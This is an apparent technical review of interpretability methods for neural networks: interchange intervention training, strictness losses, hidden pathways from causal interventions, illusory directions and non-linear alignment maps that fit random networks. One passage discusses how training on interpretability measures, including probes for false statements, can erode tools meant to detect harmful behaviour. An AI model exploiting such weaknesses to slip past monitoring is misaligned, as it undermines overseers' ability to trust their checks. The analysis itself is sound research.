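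Without the strictness loss, the networks reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the validation data, yet nodes outside the circuit consistently had large effects on the output. Adding this loss almost eliminated these effects. Their median was zero on all 16 tasks, and the largest was 9%, on the task of reporting fractions. A second measure, which tracks changes in the network's probabilities even when its answer stays the same, also separated nodes inside the circuit from those outside it much better after strict training.

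The extra term competes with the others. In short training runs on four tasks, setting the strictness weight to half the other weights worked best. Lower weights left larger effects outside the circuit, and higher weights reduced interchange intervention accuracy.

In ordinary models, nodes inside a circuit are not so cleanly separated from those outside it. Gupta and colleagues measured node effects in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Swapping a node in the circuit that earlier researchers had identified for this task gave a wrong answer 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for nodes outside it, and some outside nodes had larger effects than some inside. Both figures may include mistakes that GPT-2 makes without any swap. Strict training on a simplified version of the circuit produced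 a sharp boundary in another network, where the figures were 48% to 100% for nodes inside and at most 0.1% for nodes outside.

### What strict training leaves open

The strictness loss only trains the network to keep its output correct when one unaligned node takes its value from another input. Gupta and colleagues also tested mean and zero ablations, which the training had not used. For seven of the 16 tasks, the table gives the largest effect of any single node outside the circuit under each kind of intervention, and the network's accuracy after they replaced all of the outside nodes with their averages at once.

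| Task | Swap | Average | Zero | Accuracy, all outside nodes averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" so far | 9% | 9% | 43% | 0% |
| Fraction of opening minus closing tokens | 0% | 0% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Copy the input | 1% | 1% | 0% | 63.2% |
| Detect spam words | 0% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
| Repeat each token in a growing pattern | 0% | 0% | 1% | 64.1% |
| Abbreviate each token | 0% | 0% | 0% | 74.1% |
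| Classify tokens by emoji | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The second row shows the effects of a constant contribution. Swapping the node or setting it to its average does nothing, but setting it to zero can change every output. The node seems to add roughly the same amount on every input, and the rest of the network depends on that amount. Strict training allows this because a constant is the same in the source and the base. The constant does little harm to predictions on the task, but it makes the circuit unable to do the task without the rest of the network.

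Zero ablation showed effects on eight of the 16 tasks. Gupta and colleagues say this may mean the circuits are not entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Results from their spam detector support that doubt about the method. Zeroing any node inside its circuit changed no outputs and zeroing one outside it changed 10% of them, whereas swaps showed the opposite pattern.

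Constant contributions cannot explain the last column, where averaging all the outside nodes together left accuracy below 90% on nine of the 16 tasks. A node that never varies already equals its average, so averaging it changes nothing. On the abbreviation task, no intervention on a single outside node had any effect, yet averaging them all reduced accuracy by a quarter. The outside nodes must therefore vary with the input, and removing that variation from all of them at once lowers accuracy.

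Gupta and colleagues suggest that ablating many nodes at once pushes the network into unusual states. This is plausible, but unusual values in the outside nodes could do damage only if the rest of the network depended on them. They also point out that the first two tasks have numerical outputs, for which they count an error of 0.05 as a change. On the fraction task, accuracy rises to 84.1% if they allow errors of up to 0.25, and to 98.9% if they allow errors of up to 0.5. But the correct answer always lies between 0 and 1, so a network that always answered 0.5 would also pass with an allowed error of 0.5.

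One likely reason for the difference is that the original training algorithm swaps only one unaligned node per step. Suppose four unaligned nodes, U₁ to U₄, all hold x, and the network adds (U₁ − U₂)(U₃ − U₄) to an otherwise correct output. Swapping any one node leaves one bracket at zero, so the strictness loss is zero. Swapping U₁ and U₃ together adds (s − b)², which is 16 in the example with inputs 1 and 5. Real networks could also show what Gupta and colleagues call backup behaviour, where redundant nodes take over when another node fails.

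For another 69 networks, they changed the procedure to give each unaligned node a 50% chance of being swapped. Every combination of nodes is then equally likely, and the example above would have a positive loss. However, all the swapped values still come from one source, so the procedure never tests unaligned nodes whose values come from several inputs.

The strictness loss also covers only inputs like those in training. An unaligned node might have no effect on the answer for these inputs but still affect it for others, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. The digit network trained with untyped swaps passed nearly all swaps on training images but few on new ones, and the strictness loss does not rule out a similar gap for unaligned nodes.

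### Does plain training implement the circuit?

Gupta and colleagues conclude that networks trained without the strictness loss do not correctly implement the desired circuits. This is compatible with Geiger and colleagues' proof that a zero loss makes the high-level model a causal abstraction of the network, because the two results concern different claims.

The proof is about interventions on aligned parts. In the general theory of causal abstraction, the translation from the network to the high-level model discards the unaligned parts and connects whatever influences them directly to whatever they influence. Their effects become part of the equations between the remaining variables. For example, in the network that adds three numbers, the neurons below L₁ are unaligned, but they compute the x + y that L₁ holds. Swapping one of them would change the answer, but this would not be evidence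 that L₁ does not hold x + y.

When Gupta and colleagues say that a network implements a circuit, they mean that everything in the computation that depends on the input happens inside the circuit. A large effect outside the circuit refutes this stronger claim but not the causal abstraction. Their verdict therefore seems right about circuits but too broad as a judgement on the original method.

Changing an answer by setting V requires only the causal abstraction, but grading a tool for finding circuits, or being sure that a network has no other route to a decision, requires the stronger claim. Even strict training supports the stronger claim only for the kinds of intervention it used.

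### When a measure becomes a training target

Small effects outside the circuit after strict training mainly show that the optimisation worked, as does high interchange intervention accuracy after interchange intervention training. The ablations that the training did not use are more informative, and they gave worse results.

This is an example of a general argument against training on interpretability measures. A measure is useful because its score correlates with some property of interest in the networks on which researchers developed it. Training on the measure rewards any change that improves the score, even if the property doesn't change. A good score then becomes weaker evidence of the property. The concern is greatest for tools meant to detect harmful behaviour, since people may go on trusting a tool that no longer works. Some critics therefore want to use interpretability only for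 testing, not in training.

The strength of the argument depends partly on whether the training signal can change what is being measured. Human compassion may be a case where it mostly cannot. People find it unpleasant to believe that a friend is suffering, even when the friend is far away, so something in the brain turns beliefs into rewards. But on this account, the brain updates its beliefs according to how well they predict events, and uses the rewards to change what a person wants. The reward therefore does not directly change the belief that triggers it, though it can still do so indirectly. An ordinary neural network does not separate beliefs from rewards in this way unless someone designs it to.

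Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published in February 2026, describes training a language model with rewards from a probe that detects false statements. The probe ran on a frozen copy of the model, which the training could not change. Goodfire, a company that wants to use interpretability to guide training and so has a stake in the result, reports that the method reduced false statements and kept working over billions of tokens of training. It was surprised to find that the probe also still worked on the trained model. This is evidence against the view that training on a measure always ruins it, but it covers only one kind of behaviour and one training setup. Goodfire agrees that simpler versions of the method fail.

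Interchange intervention training has no such separation, because its gradient passes directly through the parts that the measure tests. Its defenders, however, have a reply that does not work for probes. A probe's score is a sign of something else, such as whether a statement is false. But if causal structure consists only of responses to interventions, as Geiger and colleagues hold, then once a network responds correctly to every possible swap of V, there is no further property that the score could fail to measure.

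This reply seems right, but it applies only to the interventions in the definition. A high score on new swaps of V is good evidence about V, even after training on other swaps of V, but it is poor evidence about parts of the network that the score doesn't cover.

### Testing with interventions that the training did not use

As a remedy, Goodfire proposes using one set of interpretability techniques for training and a different set for testing. This division is practical because techniques used in training must use little enough compute to run constantly, while tests before release can be slow and thorough. Goodfire describes the proposal as hypothetical for now. It also acknowledges that the most successful current tools share an assumption about how networks represent information, so they could all fail together.

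The ablations in *InterpBench* have a similar limit. Whether they use swaps, averages or zeros, they replace the whole output of an attention head or other large component, so they would not reveal that a head inside the circuit performs a second computation alongside its assigned one.

A held-out test for an interchange-trained network could include new inputs, swaps of several variables from different sources, and swaps of random groups of unaligned nodes, as long as the researcher left these out of training. When Gupta and colleagues began training on joint swaps of unaligned nodes, for instance, joint swaps became less useful as an independent check.

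Asiaee explains how to run such a test so that its result has a definite meaning. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers, because the result can depend heavily on them. In one experiment, Asiaee shrank a layer of a digit classifier from 512 neurons to 256 and compared the smaller network with the original after swapping neurons between images. The two networks agreed 99.0% of the time when each neuron had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

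A random sample of 738 swaps is enough to estimate an accuracy to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, provided the sample size is fixed in advance. Researchers who keep checking the result and stop when it looks good need wider margins of error, and Asiaee gives margins that remain valid under repeated checking. Someone who tries K alignments and reports the best one should also account for that selection, for example by dividing the permitted error probability by K.

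It is also possible to look for failures without distorting the score. Let Π be the distribution of interventions that the claim is about, and let q̃ be one that concentrates on likely failures. Asiaee draws each intervention i from a mixture of the two and gives its result a weight:

q(i) = (1 − α)Π(i) + α·q̃(i), w(i) = Π(i)/q(i).

An intervention that the search makes more likely gets proportionally less weight, so the weighted average still estimates the accuracy under Π. With α = 0.3, no result has a weight above 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The search is better for finding failures than for confirming a high score. In the digit experiment, the search needed 131 swaps to establish an accuracy of at least 90%, compared with 64 under ordinary random sampling.

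Such methods make the estimate reliable, but as Asiaee notes, they cannot show that the chosen measure captures the causal structure of interest. A very precise estimate of accuracy for swaps of V would still give no information about U₁ and U₂.

### Finding the inputs where an interpretation fails

An average can also hide where the failures are. If an interpretation holds on 90% of inputs, and a swap fails whenever the base or the source comes from the other 10%, the interchange intervention accuracy is 81%. Failures scattered across all inputs could produce the same accuracy.

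Li and colleagues designed their method to tell these cases apart. They take two inputs and swap in both directions. If every swap gives the predicted output, they connect the two inputs in a graph. They then look for a large group of inputs in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected, and train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to it. The classifier guards against a group that fits only the examples used to find it.

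Researchers gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google, ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked it a question about one of them. They tested the hypothesis that the model keeps track of who did what, and finds the answer, by the statement's position in the list. The model answered more than 98% of the questions correctly, but only 24% of the pairs of inputs were connected. The interpretation worked for questions about the first three statements or the last one, and mostly failed for the six in between. When a classifier used the model's internal features to select the inputs, accuracy within the selected group was 98%.

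In a second experiment, Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate expressions of the form "(A and B) or C". A search found a location that seemed to hold the final answer, with an accuracy of about 78%. Separating the inputs this hypothesis explained well from the rest showed that the location actually held C. In the well-explained group, "A and B" was almost always false, so C matched the final answer. Repeating the procedure on "A and B" revealed the earlier steps of the calculation.

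Li and colleagues studied networks that had no interchange intervention training, but the method could also be useful for networks that did. If a researcher swapped the values of unaligned nodes instead of aligned ones, the graph would show the inputs on which those nodes affect the answer. This might reveal a shortcut that the network uses only for certain inputs, even if the shortcut hardly changed the average.

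A well-explained group supports the interpretation only if the variable takes different values within that group. In a third experiment, Li and colleagues looked for directions in Llama-3.1-8B that represent the language of a city. The directions they found had an accuracy of 14.3% on held-out data, but about 98% within a group of English-speaking cities and within a group of Spanish-speaking ones. When every city in a group has the same language, a swap should never change the answer, so directions with no effect would score just as well.

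## Interventions that create states no input produces

An interchange intervention can combine activations that no single input produces together, as in the AND network's failed swaps. The swap can then give the predicted output by a route the network never uses on real inputs. A swap is certain to stay inside the natural distribution only if every value of the swapped part can occur with every value of the rest.

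### How far a swap can go

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove for a simple shape that combining coordinates from two natural states can produce a state outside the natural set. Suppose the natural states of a class fill a disc with centre c and radius r. The source is at c + (r, 0) and the base at c + (0, r), both on the edge. Taking the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base gives c + (r, r). This point is r√2 from the centre, so it lies about 0.41r outside the disc.

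The general theorem is that swapping coordinates between states in a set always gives another state in the set if and only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates take. Any such combination can be built by starting from a state with the right first coordinate and swapping in each remaining coordinate from a state that has the right value. If every swap stays within the set, the final combination must be in it. A convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points, meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes.

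The theorem guarantees that, for any other convex set, some swaps produce a point outside the set, but not that most do. If states are spread evenly over the disc, only about 9.5% of random pairs give a point outside it.

Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a small number of learned features. Boundless distributed alignment search extends distributed alignment search by also learning how many directions to swap. The researchers compared altered and natural states using earth mover's distance, the least average distance that points in one set must move to match another. All three methods produced states that were further from natural states than a comparison set of natural states was.

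### Harmless departures and hidden pathways

Some departures have no effect. If the next layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and v is a vector for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues extend this to any later computation ψ and set of states X. The harmless changes are then

N(ψ, X) = { v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X }.

A departure can also be harmless if later layers use only the sign of a value. Replacing a 2 with a 5 may then create a new combination of values without affecting those layers. But whether a departure is harmless depends on the claim being made, because one that leaves the output unchanged could still mislead someone studying a layer between the intervention and the output.

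The harmful cases involve hidden pathways, which are units, directions or subcircuits that are inactive on natural states but affect the output after an intervention. Grant and colleagues give an example with three ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)  
u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)  
u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network chooses class A if the sum of the three is above zero, and class B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class-B state to turn it into class A.

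| State | h | (u₁, u₂, u₃) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

The patch works in both cases. In case 1 it works only through u₃, which is inactive on every natural state, so its success is not evidence of how the network normally recognises class A. In case 2 it works through u₁, which the network also uses for one of its natural class-A states.

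As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched state to the nearest point between the natural class-A states, and the decision no longer flips. But that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) in both cases, so the patch that worked through u₁ also fails the check. A state can lie between natural states without behaving like them. This point is the average of the two natural class-A states, but its sum is 0, so the network assigns it to class B.

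A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context value c that comes from elsewhere in the network. The scores become

A: u₁ + u₂ + 0.5u₃  
B: 0.25  
C: u₃ + c − 1.

In case 1, A and B tie at 0.25 on the patched state, and the tie goes to A. C scores c − 0.5, so it wins once c exceeds 0.75. On natural states u₃ is zero, and with these weights C cannot win until c exceeds 1.25. When c is between 0.75 and 1.25, C therefore wins on the patched state but not on any natural state. An experiment that only used contexts with c below 0.75 would not reveal this difference.

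### Keeping swapped states close to natural ones

To reduce such departures, Grant and colleagues use a counterfactual latent loss. After a swap, the high-level model specifies which value each variable should now have. They collect natural states with those values and take their average, h_CL. The loss compares this with the swapped state ĥ:

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ (ĥ · h_CL) / (‖ĥ‖ ‖h_CL‖).

The first term is the squared distance between the two states, and the second lowers the loss when they point in the same direction. The total loss is ε·L_CL plus the usual loss on outputs. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε brought swapped states closer to natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy.

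They then applied a version of the counterfactual latent loss to each variable's directions separately, without the loss on outputs. They tested this on an artificial task with ten classes on a two-by-five grid, plus 16 dimensions of noise. Training on outputs alone gave a distance of 0.032 and an interchange intervention accuracy of 0.997, compared with 0.007 and 0.9988 for the counterfactual latent loss alone.

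Smaller departures were also associated with higher accuracy on classes left out of the fitting. Across 30 alignment maps, accuracy on these classes fell by about 0.34 percentage points for each 0.01 increase in distance, and distance accounted for 73% of the variation. At that rate, reducing the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 would correspond to a gain of less than one percentage point. The 30 maps came from three different combinations of losses, so part of the association may reflect the choice of loss rather than distance.

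In all these tests, the loss trained only the alignment map, while the network stayed frozen. The method also needs natural states with the right combination of values, which may not exist. An average of natural states can also be a poor target. In the ReLU example, the network assigns the average for class A to class B.

Keeping a swapped activation close to the original also keeps its interactions with the states of other components small. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that the measured effect of swapping one component includes these interactions, and prove that they grow with the distance between the two activations. They suggest using the interactions as a diagnostic, because large ones can show that a conclusion holds only for certain prompts.

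But closeness to natural states doesn't show that the network used its normal route. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and Liu and Chen could switch them off to see which successful swaps depended on them. On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", two standard measures of distance from natural states did worse than chance at picking out these swaps, because they tended to be closer to natural states than the other swaps.

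In a better test, Liu and Chen repeated each swap while keeping every later neuron they analysed within the range it has in natural runs with the same output. If the decision weakened, it had depended on unusual activity. The test worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, but was unreliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

They also found that optimisation selects for hidden pathways. When they ran distributed alignment search on the pronoun task, using models with pathways that pushed neurons out of range, 81% to 100% of the search's successes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, penalising unusual activity in later layers reduced this share from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

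Such pathways may be less common in unaltered models, where at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range activity. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that had to avoid the most obvious directions. About 30% of its successes on a grammar task showed signs of a hidden pathway. The true rates could be higher, because the test behind these figures detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which every neuron stayed within its range.

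### The dispute over dormant directions

The argument about whether such successes are misleading began in 2023. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how swapping a single direction can seem to locate a variable that the network does not use there. Their smallest example copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 2h₂ + h₃.

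The unit h₁ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. h₂ could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero. Only h₃ carries x to the output.

Suppose the base is 1 and the source is 5, and we swap the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines h₁ and h₂. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), because the difference in the disconnected unit h₁ activates the dormant unit h₂. The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had swapped h₃, although h₃ has not changed.

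Makelov and colleagues tested for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the sentences that the model should complete with "Mary" rather than "John". They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that encodes the order of the two names. They compared the MLP in layer 8, which earlier research had found unimportant for this task, with the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

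| What is swapped | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that affects later computation | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three swaps have similar effects. In the MLP, most of the effect disappears without the disconnected part, and swapping the whole activation slightly helps the model. Makelov and colleagues therefore call the MLP direction an illusion. They expect similar directions in many MLPs, because these layers have far more activations than outputs. This MLP has 3,072 activations and 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on later layers.

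Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test for an illusion also rejects correct answers. In the three-unit network, they apply it to h₃, the direction that everyone agrees carries x. Removing the part that doesn't affect the output leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector gives 1.8 rather than 5, which loses 80% of the effect.

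That figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues expected the loss to grow if they rescaled the vector to length one, as a normal swap requires, but the output is then 5 and the loss disappears. Their objection still holds for this network. In the same test, the supposedly illusory direction gives 2.6 without rescaling and 5 with it, so both directions fail at the reduced length and pass at length one.

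Wu and colleagues also argue that natural activations usually vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a learned direction that includes some of this variation is not suspicious. They see the result as a fact about the network's geometry. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the three-unit network could make the illusory direction the faithful one, but reply that real components such as attention heads and MLPs have different roles, so rotations that mix them would give worse explanations.

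The two sides agree more about GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of swaps, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream. Wu and colleagues reproduced this contrast and concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order. They consider the 4% score a failed search that misled no one. Makelov and colleagues think the effect still matters because several components often contribute to one answer, and three such contributions together could change it.

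Makelov and colleagues also found directions that change a model's answer to a factual question, such as which city a landmark is in. Wu and colleagues object that Makelov's team fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so it only has to return the source's answer. Geiger, who co-wrote this reply, also became an author on the published version of Makelov's paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024), which says that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits to a small dataset. The paper recommends searching in places that all information must pass through, such as the residual stream, and checking how a direction works as well as whether it changes the output.

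### When training changes the weights

In these disputes, the hidden pathway was already in the network, or researchers had planted it. Interchange intervention training could create one, because it rewards correct outputs in artificial states and can change how the network processes them. Suppose the network that adds three numbers computes the full sum T by a separate route, and two ReLU units compare T with L₁ + z:

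output = T + ReLU(L₁ + z − T) − ReLU(T − L₁ − z).

In an ordinary run, L₁ is x + y, both ReLU units are zero, and the answer comes from T. With the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), swapping L₁ changes its value to 9 and leaves T at 6. The first ReLU unit then adds 6, so the output is 12, as the high-level model requires. The network passes every swap of L₁ and also passes swaps of T, so the strictness loss would not detect the extra route. Setting both ReLU units to zero would leave ordinary answers unchanged, but swaps of L₁ would no longer work.

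Because the formula always equals L₁ + z, the network arguably does implement the algorithm in a roundabout way. This argument is weaker if the correction starts only when the gap between T and L₁ + z is large. The network would then follow T in ordinary runs, even if L₁ were slightly wrong, and follow L₁ only after a swap, so its success on swaps would be weak evidence about how it gets its ordinary answers.

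Grant and colleagues kept the network frozen, and Liu and Chen built their pathways by hand, so neither paper shows how often training creates such a pathway. The closest evidence is mixed. Tang and colleagues' models used partly different attention heads to report natural and replaced values. But interchange intervention training made the navigation network more accurate on unseen small cylinders, so training on artificial states did change its ordinary runs.

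The best defence of training on artificial states is that they test whether a mechanism is modular, meaning that each part does the same job whatever the other parts are doing. Ordinary runs often can't show this, because the parts vary together. If x + y always equalled z in the data, ordinary runs couldn't show whether the network added L₁ to z or doubled z, but a swap that gave L₁ and z different values could. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) supplies the philosophical basis for this view by treating a computational explanation as a causal one, which has to show what would happen if things were different.

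A state can also seem artificial only because the collected data lacks an input that produces it. In the digit task, typed swaps created internal states that no training image produced but that test images later did. Training can remove the problem by making each part of a layer hold only its own variable. If the inputs also include every combination of values, every swap then creates a state that some input produces. The AND network would have this property if each neuron depended on only one input.

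This defence shows that a network must handle artificial states correctly to count as modular. It doesn't show that a network that does so uses the same route in ordinary runs, as the example with T shows. To check the route, a researcher could use Liu and Chen's test and repeat the swaps while holding later units within their natural ranges. In the example, this would keep both ReLU units at zero, and the swaps of L₁ would fail.

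## Fitting an algorithm to a network with random weights

The alignment maps described so far have been simple. Researchers either swapped neurons directly or rotated a layer before the swap. But the general definition of causal abstraction allows any alignment map φ that has an inverse. To perform a swap, a researcher applies φ to the activations of both runs, copies the coordinates assigned to the variable V, and applies the inverse map to get back to activations:

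h_new = φ⁻¹( φ(h_base), with the coordinates of V taken from φ(h_source) ).

If φ is complicated enough, it can itself carry out the algorithm, so the swap gives the predicted output almost regardless of what the network computes.

### A map that performs the missing step

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The task is again to decide whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal. The high-level model computes B₁, which is 1 if the objects in the first pair are equal, and B₂, defined the same way for the second pair. It outputs 1 if B₁ and B₂ match.

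In their circuit, by contrast, a unit D₁ records whether the first pair is equal, but nothing else in the circuit uses it. Another unit, D₂, computes the final answer directly from all four objects and sends it to the output. The alignment map sets B₁ = D₁, and sets B₂ to 1 if D₁ and D₂ match and to 0 otherwise.

Suppose both pairs are equal in the base, so all four values are 1, and the first pair is unequal in the source. Swapping B₁ gives B₁ = 0 and B₂ = 1. To turn these back into circuit values, the inverse map sets D₂ to 1 only if B₁ and B₂ match, so D₂ becomes 0. The circuit then outputs 0, matching the high-level model. Every other swap works too, because the inverse map compares B₁ with B₂, which the circuit never does.

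### Any algorithm, almost any network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a map with a perfect score exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions.

| Condition | What the proof uses it for | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, perhaps without end | Most possible activations remain unused | Text and digital images, but not arbitrary real numbers |
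| Different inputs produce different activations in every layer | The map can recover the whole input | Almost certain in transformers with random weights, if rounding is ignored; other networks can lose information |
| In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output | The map has somewhere to send each swapped state | Apparently true of language models in practice |
| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a coordinate to spare in each layer | The spare coordinate keeps a record of the base | Most reasonable algorithms in a large network |
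| The network solves the task | The map cannot correct an ordinary run | Not true of random networks |

The proof first gives every state the network can reach a code in which any one coordinate is enough to identify the state. This is possible because the network can reach only countably many states, while a coordinate can take uncountably many values. The coordinate assigned to a variable therefore encodes the whole input, and so determines the variable's value under any algorithm.

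A swap then creates a code that belongs to no input, so the inverse map can send it to any unused activations. In the network that adds three numbers, let the base be (1, 3, 5) and the source (4, 5, 6). After the swap, the variable's coordinate identifies the source and the spare coordinate identifies the base. The inverse map can therefore send the code to activations that make the network output 14 if the variable is supposed to be x + y, or 12 if it is supposed to be y + z. There are always enough unused activations, because a small enough change to a state leaves the network's answer the same.

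The inverse map is in effect a table of answers that the network only has to read out. Measuring how far the activations are from the natural distribution would not necessarily reveal this, because the activations for 14 could lie arbitrarily close to the natural state for (4, 5, 5), which is where a faithful swap of x + y should lead.

### Random weights in practice

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a sample of inputs. To test whether it can be learned, Sutter and colleagues repeated distributed alignment search with reversible neural networks as alignment maps. These networks are non-linear but always have an inverse, and adding layers or neurons makes them more flexible.

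The network for the equality task had three hidden layers of 16 neurons. In the trained network, rotations gave much lower interchange intervention accuracy in the third layer than in the first two, which seemed to show where the two equalities were easy to find. Non-linear maps gave nearly perfect accuracy in every layer, so this difference disappeared.

They then tried networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. The most flexible map still reached over 80% accuracy in the best of five runs, where guessing gives about 50%. For language models, the task was to complete a sentence with "Mary" rather than "John". The high-level model had one variable, the order in which the two names appear and repeat. The language models came from Pythia, a family with published checkpoints from throughout training. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on randomly initialised models of every size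 tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters.

These results go beyond the theorem, which requires a network that solves the task. A random network can pass because the score comes from swaps between different inputs. Each swap gives the map a new combination of coordinates, so the map can produce the right answer even when the network's ordinary answer is wrong.

Non-linear maps did not fit every hypothesis. One rival hypothesis for the equality task was that the layer stores only the identity of the first object, and its accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. The trained network had not discarded the information, since 1.28 million inputs all produced different states. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on 1,000 examples, it reached over 99% accuracy on them, but with 1.28 million it did not exceed 55% even on the training data. The map was probably too small to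 memorise so many answers.

### What the measure can still reveal

A flexible map can fit a network before it has learned anything, but simpler maps fit well only after training. The largest Pythia model began to learn the name task around step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the one with random weights. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Linear maps were close to perfect only at the end, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance. The small equality network showed a similar trend.

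Interchange intervention accuracy can therefore still be informative if researchers look for the simplest map that succeeds. On the name task, training seems to have put the order of the names into a form that a simple map can find and change. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them to favour linear representations, but that they cannot formally justify doing so. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they may have learned part of the task themselves.

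A drop in linear accuracy is also hard to interpret. On a logic task, linear accuracy for one algorithm first rose and then fell in the last two layers, while non-linear accuracy stayed nearly perfect. The network may have stopped using that algorithm, or it may have encoded the same variables non-linearly.

### Several algorithms in one small network

Several algorithms can fit one network even without flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit.

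They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate by dividing its activations into a range for 0 and a range for 1. Each circuit had 535.8 consistent readings on average, or about 45,500 in total across all the circuits.

Starting from algorithms instead, they tested two ways of computing XOR: "(A or B) and not (A and B)", and "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". Both fitted the network with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, in 159 different ways altogether. The same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations, so this figure greatly overstates the number of distinct algorithms. But since two different algorithms scored perfectly, a perfect score does not identify the algorithm.

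The problem grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 starting from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 starting from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one way to fit an algorithm. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

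Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Any explanation that reliably predicts or controls the network is enough for someone who only wants to do that, but finding out which steps the network takes requires a stricter test. In these experiments, preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring a causal reason for leaving out each omitted part. The strictness loss in *InterpBench* enforces something similar for unaligned parts.

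### Choosing which maps to allow

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores non-linearly, but if they allow any map, they can fit any algorithm to the network. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

Researchers usually respond by using only linear maps. Later layers begin by taking weighted sums, so they plausibly use information mostly in a linear form. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store symbols non-linearly, with the direction of a vector giving the symbol and its length giving the position.

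Linear maps can also produce false matches. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is male or female but connects to nothing. A different direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Suppose the layer stores the pair (number, gender), with −1 for singular, 1 for plural, −2 for male and 2 for female. "The man" is (−1, −2) and "the woman" is (−1, 2). Swapping the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 from "the woman" into "the man" gives (1, 0). The number value is now plural, so the verb changes from "is" to "are". Gender seems to control the verb, although the model never uses the gender neuron.

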